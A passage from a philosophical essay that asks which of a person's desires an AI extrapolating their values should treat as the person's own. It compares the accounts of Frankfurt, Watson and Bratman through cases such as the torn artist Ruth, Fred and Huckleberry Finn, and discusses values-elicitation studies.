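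Frankfurt's remedy for ambivalence is to side with one desire and treat the other as an outlaw. Velleman argues that something like this remedy made Freud's patient, the Rat Man, ill. Freud described the patient's personality as split between love and hate, but Velleman doesn't think the ambivalence itself was the illness, because most people have some hostility towards parents they love and it doesn't make them ill. According to Freud, the neurosis came from the patient's repression of his hatred, which kept the two feelings apart so that neither could moderate the other.

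Frankfurt replied that repressing a desire means hiding it in the unconscious, which identification does not require. The unwilling addict, for example, is fully aware of his craving. This distinction is fair, and Velleman had allowed for it. He thinks the Rat Man would hardly have been healthier if he had rejected his hatred consciously, and that he needed to accept it as part of himself. But Frankfurt's 2004 lectures weaken his reply, because they describe people pushing away unacceptable desires by "barriers of repression and inhibition", which they may put up without being aware of it. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends wholeheartedness against criticism inspired by Velleman. He agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression, and thinks Frankfurt's earlier work yields a better version of the view.

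Velleman's argument is partly about mental health, and a person could own an unhealthy attitude. But he also suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to us for a poor reason. We are afraid that our anger might destroy our love, and it would be comforting to think that only the love belonged to our real self. Jech (2009) reaches a related conclusion in *Wholehearted Love*. He argues that Frankfurt, by making caring the source of all practical reasons, leaves no independent standard by which a person could properly disown something they still care about. Dissociating oneself from a desire would then be little more than self-deception.

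Frankfurt imagines a father who dearly loves his son and has a sudden desire to kill him, unconnected with anything in their lives. The father recoils, and Frankfurt says the desire gives him no reason to kill his son, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. Few people would want an AI to give the desire even a little weight on the father's behalf. The Rat Man's hatred of his father was different, because it had a history in their relationship and coloured much of what he did. Both men recoil from what they find in themselves, so recoiling can't be what distinguishes the two cases.

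The Fred whose desire to murder Steve is repressed may be wholehearted only because he doesn't know he has it. If an AI extrapolated a Fred with more self-knowledge, that Fred would be aware of the desire. He might reject it at once, as the father does, or he might discover that he has resented Steve for twenty years, with some cause, and that part of him doesn't want to stop. In the second case, knowing more would have made him less unified, and it would be hard to maintain that the ignorant Fred had the better claim to speak for him.

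### Reasons to stay divided

Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence is often the right response to a world that contains more than one good thing. They describe John, who grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the yearly whale hunt. At college he comes to care just as deeply about animals. Home for the summer, he wants to join the hunt and also wants not to, and he doesn't side with either desire. He thinks the other hunters and his fellow activists are each missing something, as he would be if he became wholehearted.

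People who hear such a case tend to look for a way out, such as a quota on whales or a robot whale to hunt. Feldman and Hazlett take this as a sign of how reluctant we are to admit that two things worth loving can be incompatible. They add that John's conflict is part of what makes him who he is, so in one sense a wholehearted John wouldn't be John. Another of their examples is a parent who values both her child's safety and independence, and it isn't obvious that a good parent would ever stop feeling that conflict.

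Frankfurt concedes that it can be reasonable to feel drawn in several directions, but he denies that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake. He compares a divided will to a self-contradictory belief and thinks it prevents effective action. Feldman and Hazlett answer that John wants two things that exclude each other, to hunt this summer and not to hunt, as someone might want two meals but have money for only one. He doesn't want the impossible combination of both. He can also weigh the considerations and act, though whatever he does won't express a united will. Frankfurt also objects that there is no truth about what an ambivalent person wants. Feldman and Hazlett reply that this kind of indeterminacy isn't bad in itself, since a man's life doesn't get worse when he has lost enough hair that it's unclear whether he is bald, then improve when he loses the rest.

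They defend ambivalence as part of a good life, which is a separate question from ownership. Frankfurt could accept everything they say about John's wellbeing and still maintain that neither desire has the authority to represent him. But this describes John oddly. He cares about his love of the hunt, would fight to keep it, and wants it to move him, unlike a craving he merely found in himself. The same is true of his concern for the whales.

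Chen separates identification from wholeheartedness by distinguishing weak from strong identification. Someone identifies weakly with a desire if they actively endorse it as their own, whether or not they also endorse something opposed to it. They identify strongly if they endorse it without any conflict. Chen argues that weak identification is enough for ownership, and that the difference between the two lets ownership come in degrees. On this view John owns both his loves and Ruth owns both her wishes, which is more believable than that they own neither. It also means that an AI can't use ownership to decide which of Ruth's two wishes to act on.

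### The artist and the parent

Suppose Ruth hasn't yet answered the residency offer. The residency would last two years, and her daughter would stay at home with her father. Meanwhile, the owner of Ruth's studio building wants to sell it to a developer. An AI acting on Ruth's extrapolated wishes could treat her conflict in four ways.

| Treatment | Should Ruth take the residency? | Should the AI help to save the studio? |
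|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate until one wish wins | Yes if the artist wins, no if the parent wins | Probably only if the artist wins |
| Weigh the wishes | Whatever the weights favour, perhaps a shorter stay | Yes, if the artist's wish weighs enough |
| Keep both wishes | The AI leaves this to Ruth | Yes, since one wish supports it and the other doesn't oppose it |
| Return no answer | No answer | No answer |

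Extrapolating until one wish wins could leave the AI guessing, although the approach is attractive because Ruth might well settle the matter if she had longer to think. Suppose the AI models a thousand ways her next ten years could go. In 600 of them she ends up a contented mother who paints on Sundays, and in 400 a contented painter who sees her daughter in the holidays. Acting on the 600 would be a guess. The majority might also depend on things like the price of childcare, which tell us little about where Ruth stands now.

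Weighing the two wishes avoids the guess, since Ruth has both today and one may be stronger. If she wanted only time in the studio and time with her daughter, a compromise could give her a fair amount of each. But she wants to be devoted, and part of each wish is that the other should give way. A compromise might make her the person she least wants to be, a mother who keeps looking at the clock and a painter who never finishes anything. Frankfurt also denies that a desire's strength gives it any authority, and it isn't clear what else the AI would be measuring.

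Neither keeping both of Ruth's wishes nor returning no answer tells her whether to go, but the two lead an AI to act differently. An AI that keeps both wishes will save the studio and protect her time with her daughter, because she cares about each, while one that treats her as having no relevant wishes will let the developer have the building.

CEV mostly supports keeping both wishes and leaving the residency open. Ruth's future choice has spread because it is unpredictable, and her volition is also muddled if she would regret both going and staying. Yudkowsky warns that uncertainty about what kind of person you would like to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. His rules concern humanity's combined volition, but they apply naturally to Ruth. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends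 itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Because spread and muddle weaken prohibitions less than instructions to act, Ruth's wishes might be too uncertain to justify sending her abroad but still firm enough to justify stopping someone from demolishing the studio.

CEV doesn't rule out the first treatment altogether. If Ruth became a contented mother in 990 of the thousand futures, her volition would have little spread, and the AI could reasonably treat the question as settled. Yudkowsky expects that wanting to be a better person will make some people's choices more predictable in this way. But when CEV combines different people's volitions, it favours strong, clear wishes over muddled ones. Ruth's neighbour, who has wanted a car park on the site for years without ever doubting it, could therefore have more influence than she does. If Feldman and Hazlett are right, some people would lose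 influence because they had noticed more of what was at stake.

Leaving options open isn't neutral either. If Ruth has to accept the residency by Friday, an AI that waits for her to decide has in effect kept her at home. Her daughter will also be four for only a year. The AI could try to get the deadline moved, or tell Ruth that she is about to let it pass, but it can't keep both options open indefinitely.

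### Unity before and after extrapolation

If we nevertheless keep Frankfurt's requirement that people own only the values about which they are wholehearted, we have to decide whether to apply it before or after extrapolating their values.

If we apply the test of wholeheartedness before extrapolation, Ruth owns neither of her wishes about art and motherhood, and John owns neither of his loves. Many people are similarly divided about their parents, their religion, their ambitions and the place they come from, so they may own few values by this test. Frankfurt thinks that nearly everyone cares about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having some contact with other people, and it is hard to imagine being ambivalent about those for long. An AI would do well to protect these things, but it could know that Ruth cares about them without extrapolating her volition.

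If we apply the requirement after extrapolation, many more values will pass, because extrapolation gives people time to resolve their conflicts. But all thousand of the modelled Ruths are content, including the 600 mothers and the 400 painters, so they all pass. An AI that extrapolates until the conflict ends can only return a wholehearted person, if it returns anyone. The stopping rule produces this result even if nobody has tampered with Ruth. Since Frankfurt doesn't think it matters how people came to be satisfied, he has little ground to object.

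Chen's weaker requirement avoids the first difficulty, because the present Ruth owns both wishes and the AI can work from both. It also removes the temptation to manufacture unity, since she can own her wishes while divided. But the AI still has no way to choose between the contented mother and the contented painter. Knowing why each of them stopped being torn would help. One Ruth might have chosen her daughter because she realized that the child would need her for only a few years and that the painting could wait. Another might have made the same choice because she was too tired to paint. They are equally satisfied, but only the first reached her answer by judging what was worth doing.

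## Watson's valuational system as the test

Watson bases his account on the difference between judging what is worth doing and merely losing a desire, as the tired Ruth did. In 1975 he argued that a person's standpoint consists of what they judge to be good or worthwhile. A desire without such a judgment doesn't represent them, however strong it is and whatever other desires they have about it.

### Wanting something and thinking it good

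Watson takes this distinction from Plato and explains it by contrast with Hume, using the terms of decision theory. A person gives each possible outcome a value, works out from the probabilities how desirable each action is, and picks the best. For Hume, reason is used only in the calculation, and the initial values depend on what the person happens to want. Plato thinks reason sets those values too. On this view, to think something good is already to want it, so people's judgments can move them to act. Hunger, anger and fear can also move them, regardless of whether they think what they want is good, so judgment and desire can conflict.

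People usually see some value in what they want but want it more than that value warrants, like a man on a diet who values cake but values his health more. In rarer cases they see no value in it at all. Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither of them sees any positive value in the act, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh.

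A person can also have a lasting desire for something he does not value. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and contrasts him with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will make his life most fulfilling. The celibate sees some value in sex and knows he is giving it up, while the other man thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Suppose the celibate gives a sexual relationship a value of 3 and his life of abstinence a value of 10. If he came to find that life barren and its value fell to 2, he would have a reason to look for a partner. The other man gives sex a value of zero, so he would have no such reason. An AI that observed only their behaviour could not detect this difference, because both men abstain.

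Watson thinks most people value having an appetite for food as well as satisfying it, since they would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced both hunger and dinner. One also can't sort desires by their objects. The same man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he enjoys it or because he wants to be well nourished.

A desire can be expressed in moral language without being one of the person's values. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it and feel guilty, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson thinks this aversion rests only on acculturation, and that the person can be as estranged from it as from a craving.

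### From the two systems to a test

A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with their factual beliefs and estimates of probability, yields their all-things-considered judgments about what to do. Their motivational system is the set of considerations that moves them to act. Watson thinks people act freely to the extent that the two coincide. A kleptomaniac's two systems don't coincide, because his desire to steal operates independently of what he thinks worth doing. The two systems must still overlap a good deal, because if a man never felt inclined to act on one of his supposed values when the occasion arose, that would be evidence that he didn't hold it.

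Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends they would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, define "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admits it is something of a fiction that most people have an articulate conception of such a life, but he thinks we all have longer-term aims and principles we are willing to defend.

If Watson's valuational system is the test, an AI extrapolating a person's values would start from what the person judges worthwhile, correct their factual beliefs, and give no weight to desires that carry no such judgment. Correcting beliefs, as Yudkowsky does in the example of Fred's diamond, can change the resulting values. The man who blames the devil might see something good in sex once he stopped believing in the devil, or he might still think it corrupt for some other reason. The zero value he gives sex would survive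 the test only in the second case.

Watson's account also works well for unfamiliar options, because people evaluate courses of action before they consider their desires, and so can evaluate ones they have never wanted. Fred the hunter-gatherer can judge a solar system full of paperclips worthless as soon as somebody explains what paperclips are. Frankfurt's definition, by contrast, requires Fred to already have a desire that he can side with.

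### Fred and Harriet

When Fred's desire to murder Steve is deeply repressed, Frankfurt's test can exclude it only if he has a standing wish against such desires, while under Watson's test his conscious belief that murder is wrong is enough. If Fred sees nothing good in Steve's death, the desire gets no weight, even though he has never thought about having that desire.

The longer story is harder for Watson, because Fred has judged that he should kill Steve. A crude version of the test would count the plan as Fred's own. Watson can reply that the plan is a rationalization, and that he counts only what people would say without deceiving themselves. He also notices that some desires colour people's judgment while they last, so that someone values a thing only during the "onslaught" of wanting it and regrets this afterwards. That describes a fit of rage better than it describes Fred, who may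 have hated Steve for twenty years and has no calm judgment from before or after to compare. Watson acknowledges that such desires make it hard to identify a person's values.

Correcting Fred's beliefs helps more. Once he knows that hatred is his motive, his principle that hatred never justifies killing counts against killing Steve. But his stated reason was that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, and that could be true even if hatred led him to believe it. If Steve were about to kill somebody and nothing else would stop him, Fred's values and the facts might together support killing him. The answer then depends on what Steve is like, and has little to do with Fred's hope of becoming a being of pure energy.

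Frankfurt's test counts the hatred as Fred's own even if he wishes he were gentler, as long as he wants it to move him tonight. Watson would ask whether this Fred thinks there is anything good about hurting Steve. If he doesn't, the hatred doesn't count as one of his values, tonight or later.

Harriet's malice may be a mixture of desires. If she sees nothing good in her co-worker's suffering, she is like the squash player, and an AI should ignore her desire for it. But perhaps she also believes that the co-worker lied to get a promotion, and thinks it would be just if the lie came out and the promotion went to somebody else. Because she judges that outcome to be just, Watson's test would keep her desire for it, even if she would gladly be rid of the whole feeling and wants none of it to move her. On Frankfurt's test, she would then have disowned all of it. If the co-worker never lied, correcting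 Harriet's belief removes the judgment too.

The test also handles the physician who wants to crave a drug, since he values understanding his patients and sees nothing worthwhile in taking the drug. Anthony, the sociopath who wishes he wanted to help others, is a harder case. He may sincerely judge that helping people is good, and the test could then start from that judgment without first imagining a kinder version of him. But if he has never felt any inclination to help anyone, Watson's own account gives us reason to doubt that he values helping people.

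### Whether the regress moves to values

Because Watson's values concern courses of action, they don't generate a series of desires about desires. Piper doubts that this ends the regress. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Piper imagines someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon, and asks why it shouldn't define the good life for that person. Watson says a person's values define a "defensible" life, but calling them defensible doesn't make them so. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper adds that if Watson can't give reasons for holding these values, he has only moved the regress from desires to values.

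This matters less for a test of ownership than for a theory of rationality, because howling may be what the howler stands for even if he has no good reason to howl. Watson can take "defensible" to mean only that a person is willing to defend the value, which is close to what he says about ordinary people's principles.

Piper also asks which source of motivation a person identifies with. If judgment and appetite are independent, someone might feel that his appetites are the real him and that his principles are just what his mother taught him. Watson appears to assume that people side with their judgments. His best answer is that nobody can coherently disown their whole valuational system. We reject some ends from the standpoint of others, and a person who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left. So if the man sides with his appetites, he presumably thinks a spontaneous life is better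 than an obedient one, which is a value judgment.

That is a fair reply, but it comes close to making the account trivial. If siding with something is enough to count as valuing it, then "he values it" no longer explains why it is his. Watson needs an independent way to recognize a value, and the cool moment was supposed to provide one. But somebody has to decide that cool moments count, just as somebody has to decide that Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions do. Piper is therefore partly right, because the question of authority remains even though no endless series arises. An AI's designer would have to answer that question before consulting anybody.

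The reply also doesn't guarantee that a person has only one standpoint. Watson allows for ultimate conflicts, and suspects that someone who is split severely enough has no standpoint at all. Ruth's split isn't that severe, but she judges both of her lives worthwhile, so the test counts both as hers.

Watson's test doesn't settle the worry about Fred's sermon either. Watson can set aside a mere reflex of guilt, but if the sermon shaped Fred's judgment, it also shaped his values, and the test counts those as his own. Watson conceded in 1982 that the brainwashing problem he had raised against Frankfurt applies equally to his own account.

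### Football and Icelandic sagas

Watson later gave up the claim that valuing something is the same as judging it good. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he allowed that people may fully embrace a course of action they don't judge best, for example because it is fun. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, quotes Watson's admission from that paper that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", along with his reason, that judging something good doesn't always move people.

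A person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them, an example Kubala takes from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Kubala observes that there is a limit to how much anyone can value, but in principle no limit to how much they can judge valuable. This is a problem for extrapolation. If Fred learned about every literature, sport and science, he would probably judge thousands of things worthwhile that he would never care about, and an AI that relied only on his judgments might fill his life with them.

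Kubala also argues for the reverse, that someone can value a thing without believing it valuable. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and is dismayed when Spain scores in the final. He thinks his dismay fits the occasion and isn't ashamed of it. Asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. He may value only the excitement of the crowd, so Kubala suggests looking at what he does after the tournament. If he keeps following matches, he probably values the football.

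Watson's 1975 test would give Rafael's football no weight. Watson could try to treat football like dinner, as something worth having when one has the appetite for it, but Rafael has considered the question and sees nothing good in it. Widening the account would be more natural. Under the conditions Kubala keeps, a person values something if they have emotions about it that they find appropriate and they treat it as a source of reasons for action. Rafael meets these conditions, and the squash player presumably doesn't.

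Gorman's *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* proposes a still weaker condition for when an action reflects on the person who did it. Roughly, the person would have to approve on reflection, at least minimally, of being moved by the motive they acted on. Rafael easily meets this condition, and Harriet might too, if a small part of her enjoys her spite. That may be the right result when we are deciding whether to hold a spiteful remark against her, but her minimal approval would be a poor reason for an AI to arrange her co-worker's downfall.

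### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong, because he sees it as stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways give him the chance, he lies to protect Jim and then despises himself for being weak. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case famous in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly has since argued that Huck is responding to Jim as a fellow human being, and so acts for a good moral reason without recognizing it. Henry Sidgwick had earlier discussed a similar character in *Practical Ethics*, a prince whose reluctance to kill an innocent person makes him act against his conviction about his interests. Sidgwick called such conduct subjectively unreasonable but classed the feeling behind it as a moral sentiment.

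Many readers think that Huck's sympathy is more his own than the judgment that condemns it. Watson's test seems to imply the opposite. Watson might answer that Huck's belief about slavery is mere acculturation, like the aversion to divorce. But the person in that example sees no justification for the aversion, while Huck thinks he has one for his belief and can state it. Watson might also say that Huck sees some good in helping his friend Jim but judges it less important than returning what he takes to be stolen property. In that case the sympathy is among Huck's values, but an AI that followed his ranking would still hand Jim over.

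The better reply is that Huck would change his mind if he knew more and thought for longer. This is plausible, but only if he still feels the sympathy while he thinks. If an AI discarded every desire that Huck's judgment doesn't support before giving him more time to think, it might remove the sympathy that was most likely to correct him. So the test is safer if the AI applies it after extrapolation, or goes back to the discarded desires from time to time.

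Our admiration for Huck may also distort our view of what he owns. Imagine a boy whose parents oppose slavery and who sincerely judges that he ought to help a fugitive. A surge of contempt overcomes him, and he calls the slave-catchers. Few people would say that the contempt expressed his true self and that the judgment was imposed on him. If we treat the two boys differently, we are probably counting Huck's sympathy as his own because it is good. We still have a reason to call Huck's concern for Jim his own, because it is steady and has grown out of months of friendship. But if the other boy's contempt were equally steady, we would have an equally good reason to call it his.

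### Strong evaluation and values cards

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, asks more of people's judgments than Watson does. People choosing between two holidays usually ask which they would enjoy more. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, people judge their options and motives by standards of worth, as noble or base, deep or shallow. A woman evaluates a plan for revenge strongly if she gives it up because it is petty rather than because it is inconvenient. Taylor also thinks that putting such judgments into words can change them, because how we describe what matters to us partly shapes what matters to us.

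*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses Taylor's idea in studying how to find out which values an AI should follow. It defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend needs one that is open, but only its intimacy relates to what they care about.

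The study recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in replying. If they gave a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask what good thing lay behind it, or about a time they had lived by the value. It then summarized their answers in a "values card", which they could edit. Finally, participants read stories that GPT-4 had written about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser in that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links between them.

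The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants finished with a card. In the follow-up survey, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as the others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

These figures are good evidence that people can recognize themselves in a description a machine helped write, but owning a value requires more than this articulacy. Someone who began by citing the Bible and ended with a card about finding wise mentors may have discovered what she cared about, or she may have accepted something milder in its place. In either case, she could say that the card expressed her. To tell the difference, researchers could offer people well-written cards from strangers' interviews and count how many accept them,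 or return a month later to see whether people's own cards fit what they had chosen. The links in the graph are even weaker evidence of ownership, because they record what a majority thought of fictional people. Most Americans may think another value is wiser than Fred's, but that doesn't show that Fred owns it.

The interview has one advantage over Watson's definition. Because the interviewer asks what people noticed when they made real choices, Huck might mention Jim calling him his only friend. But the interviewer also has to check that the person considers attending to such things part of living well, and Huck would say that attending to Jim's words was how he went wrong.

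*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. It calls for "thick models of value", which record how a value is structured and what justifies it. A bare ranking of preferences looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or under social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair such rankings by adding full information or preferences about preferences, but Edelman and colleagues argue that each repair relies on judgments of value from outside the ranking. Watson made a similar complaint about second-order desires. The paper presents a research programme and describes thick models as still mostly theoretical. It offers no new test of whether the elicited values are people's own. It also distinguishes values from tastes and passing fads, so Rafael's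 football would probably be left out again.

Other researchers doubt that people's values can be collected in advance. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) argues that people should be able to articulate, negotiate and contest values while they use an AI system, because some of what matters to them emerges only then. This fits Watson's admission that few people have a worked-out conception of the good life. But it also means that the AI helps form the values it then serves. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, an assistant asks a user what she means by healthy living and learns that she cares about vitality and joy more than about her test results. If the assistant suggested those words, she may have recognized something she had always wanted, or she may just have liked how they sounded. Edelman and colleagues say that how to distinguish real moral assistance from subtle manipulation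 is still an open question.

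## Bratman's self-governing policies as the test

Ruth judges two lives worthwhile, one devoted to painting and one to her daughter, and Watson's test gives no way to choose between them. Michael Bratman thinks people often settle such questions by committing themselves to one option. If Ruth adopts a standing policy of putting her daughter before painting whenever the two conflict, that priority is hers on his account, even though she could sensibly have adopted the opposite policy.

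### From plans to policies about reasons

Bratman starts from ordinary planning. Ruth can reasonably want both to paint on Saturday and to spend the day at the beach, but she can't sensibly intend to do both, because an intention settles what she will do. In his review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram lists the demands that come with a plan. Once you have adopted a plan, you need a special reason to give it up. It usually begins as a sketch, and you have to fill in workable steps when the time comes. You also have to be able to carry out all your plans together, and they have to fit what you believe about the world. In return, a plan saves you a good deal of thinking. If Timna plans to study for the next two hours, she doesn't need to consider going to the cinema or the gym.

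A policy is a general intention. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who enjoys wine at dinner but wants to work afterwards, and who adopts a policy of having only one glass. Other policies are about deliberation. In Millgram's *Segmented Agency* (2013), a recruitment committee decides to give an applicant's field a great deal of weight, use affirmative action to break ties and ignore rank. A person can also have policies about how to weigh their own reasons, such as ignoring flattery when deciding whom to trust, and these are self-governing policies. In the basic case, Bratman says, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that moves you to act.

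Millgram collects several further conditions from Bratman's essays. The policy must control the person's deliberation and support its own continued influence. Its content must match its real function, which excludes a policy of sharpening every pencil before starting to write if the policy really serves to put off writing. The person must not hold the policy just because holding it is convenient, for example because someone pays them to. Finally, it must not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies. This last condition is Bratman's version of Frankfurt's satisfaction, and it is harder to meet by accident. If Ruth is too tired to want to paint, she has no conflict left, but she also needs a working policy of putting her daughter first.

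### Why a policy can represent the person

Frankfurt had trouble explaining why one desire should have authority over another. Bratman's explanation borrows from John Locke's theory of personal identity. In that theory, an old man's memory of robbing an orchard makes him the same person as the boy who robbed it. Locke's modern followers add other links, including intentions. For them, if you decide on Monday to visit your aunt and go on Friday because you decided to, your decision helps make you the same person on both days.

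Beliefs and desires can last as long as intentions, so Bratman needs another reason to rank intentions above them. According to a review of his 2007 essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reason is that intentions refer across time. When a person decides on Monday to make a visit on Friday, her intention is about what she herself will do later, and on Friday she understands the visit as carrying out her earlier plan. Policies about reasons create many such links because they shape thousands of decisions over many years. Bratman concludes that these policies have "agential authority", meaning that they can settle where the person stands.

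The first premise of the regress argument was that only an endorsement can make a desire a person's own. Bratman can reject this premise for policies. Fred's policy is his because it helps organize his life and his other policies don't oppose it, so it needs no further endorsement. This also answers Watson's complaint that second-order desires only add more contenders, since policies organize a person's life in a way that desires don't.

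The diner with the one-glass policy illustrates this authority. When someone offers her a second glass, she ranks drinking it above refusing, just this once. Bratman thinks the policy has the better claim to represent her, because her momentary ranking organizes only the present evening. He doesn't think an old policy should always win, and he says that following one against one's present evaluation is normally "policy worship". This case is different because she knows that she would regret the second glass tomorrow and would be glad to have refused it.

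Bratman's appeal to regret is stronger than the one Yudkowsky makes about Fred, because Fred's standards change along with his character. The diner holds the same standard before dinner and the day after, and departs from it only while the wine is in front of her.

### Lives that judgment leaves open

Bratman doesn't want ownership to rest on value judgments alone, because they often leave several options open. Millgram calls this "slack" and gives the example of driving to San Francisco by either of two highways. No value judgment settles which to take, so the driver has to form an intention and follow through on it.

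Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman who faced the same situation with much more at stake. He had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) treats the two as values that the young man can't compare. If he chooses his mother, then changes his mind and leaves to fight, he acts on something he values each time. But he breaks the links between his earlier and later plans, and Bratman thinks he governs his life over time less than if he had stayed.

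The same idea helps with all the literatures and sports that an educated Fred would judge worthwhile. Bratman points out that people can recognize many goods but build only some of them into their reasoning. An AI using Bratman's account would promote only the few that Fred treats as reasons.

It also shows a limit of extrapolation. Even if an AI corrected all Ruth's factual mistakes and perfected her judgment, both lives might still be open to her. If the AI then picked one, it would be choosing for her.

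The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that policies can rationally conflict with judgments, not just go beyond them. A parent may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more than her own child's, and still have a policy of giving her own child's welfare more weight. The reviewer asks why this policy isn't irrational. The question is fair for a theory of practical reason, but it matters less for deciding which values a person owns. Today's Fred feeds his own children first, and this would be his policy even if he came to think it indefensible.

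Millgram's worry about slack is more troubling here. If Ruth needed some policy and could equally well have adopted another, she may follow hers without taking it seriously. He compares this to a philosophy department that resolves to ignore candidates' strengths in history. Its members comply, but they don't regard the policy's reasons as their own. If Ruth had chosen her policy by tossing a coin last night, she would probably feel the same way about it this morning. After ten years of turning down exhibitions to be with her daughter, she probably wouldn't, which suggests that living by a policy helps to make it one's own.

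### Fred, Harriet and the addicts

Fred's principle that hatred never justifies killing is almost exactly a self-governing policy, since it gives hatred no weight in a decision to kill. He can have this policy without knowing that he hates Steve, so it can also cover a repressed hatred.

It doesn't stop him from rationalizing, however. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related problem about revenge. Someone can reason from "I desire revenge", or can leave the desire out and reason from "revenge is a justifying consideration". Bratman thinks a policy against treating the desire as a reason excludes both. The reviewer doubts this, because the two kinds of reasoning take different considerations into account. Fred's reasoning is even further from his motive, since he thinks only about the people Steve hurts. He can't apply his policy until he learns that he is acting from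 hatred.

Harriet disowns her malice in Bratman's sense if she deliberately disregards it when deciding whether to recommend her co-worker for promotion. Her wish to lose the malice isn't yet a policy, and she doesn't disown it if she only hopes to sleep better. Among Frankfurt's addicts, the willing one presumably has a policy of treating his craving as a reason, the unwilling one has a policy against doing so, and the wanton has neither.

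### A chain of permitted changes

Bratman's account suggests a way to judge values that change. A value Fred holds after a series of changes is his own if the policies he held just before each change permitted that change, and if he understands each new policy as a revision of the one before. The love of stamps that the surgeon gives Fred fails this test at the first step, because no policy of Fred's permits surgery on his affections. Values he acquires through fifty years of education might pass the test if he already has a policy of listening to people who know more than he does.

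Suppose Fred has a policy of feeding his own children first and another of repaying anyone who helps them. His policies then change in five steps.

| Step | What happens | Fred's new policy | Why his previous policies permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He learns that traders fed his children during a flood | Feed those traders' children before giving his own children second helpings | He repays people who help his children |
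| 2 | He can't find out which traders helped | Feed any trader's child in the same way | He would rather pay too much than leave this debt unpaid |
| 3 | He realizes that he has been feeding many children to whom he owes nothing | Treat any child's hunger as a reason | He has been doing so already, without saying so |
| 4 | A hungry child asks why Fred's children always eat first | Keep only the preferences he can justify to the child who goes without | If every child's hunger counts, every child deserves an answer |
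| 5 | In a famine, he can't justify his preference to an orphan, who has no father to put him first | Draw lots for the last bowl of grain | He gives up preferences that he can't justify in this way |

Fred's son loses the draw. Today's Fred would call the father he becomes a monster. Yet Fred takes each step for a reason he accepts at the time, and nobody has tricked him.

Locke's theory has a similar difficulty, which Thomas Reid raised. An old general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten it. A common reply is that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make the general and the boy the same person. A chain suits identity, because if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy. Endorsement isn't transitive in this way, since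 each policy from P0 to P4 can permit the next while P0 excludes P5. The chain is a good reason to say that the man drawing lots is Fred, but it doesn't show that today's Fred owns that man's policy.

Step 5 depends on a rule that Fred adopts only at step 4. Today's Fred has no policy of justifying himself to other people's children. We could require his present policies to permit every change, not just the policies he holds right before it. This stricter version would allow step 1, and perhaps step 2, but it would stop him well before the famine. It would also block much of what we normally call growing up. A man might learn at thirty to listen to his children, and at forty change his mind about something important because of what they told him, even though no policy he held at twenty allowed for this.

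Bratman's later work gives some support to the stricter version. He compares governing one's life over time to acting together with other people. When people share an intention, each intends the joint activity to come about partly through the others' intentions, and their detailed plans must fit together. Someone who plans at noon how to answer questions at an evening interview is in a similar position with her later self. At noon she expects to act on the intention she will have in the evening, and in the evening she sees herself as following through on her earlier plan. Bratman also mentions people who build a cathedral over several generations. If each generation approved a modest change to the design and the result was a market hall, the last builders would hardly have carried out the first builders' plan.

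But according to Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, the rational requirement Bratman proposes applies only to someone who intended to do something and has remained confident throughout that their grounds support it. By the famine, Fred is no longer confident that his own children should eat first, so he can abandon his original policy without violating the requirement.

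One could look for continuity in a more general plan or policy. Bratman describes a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps the larger plan of earning a law degree. Fred might likewise keep a policy of doing right by children through all five steps. But almost any change would fit a policy this loose, including a change to giving his son away.

### Small steps and long distances

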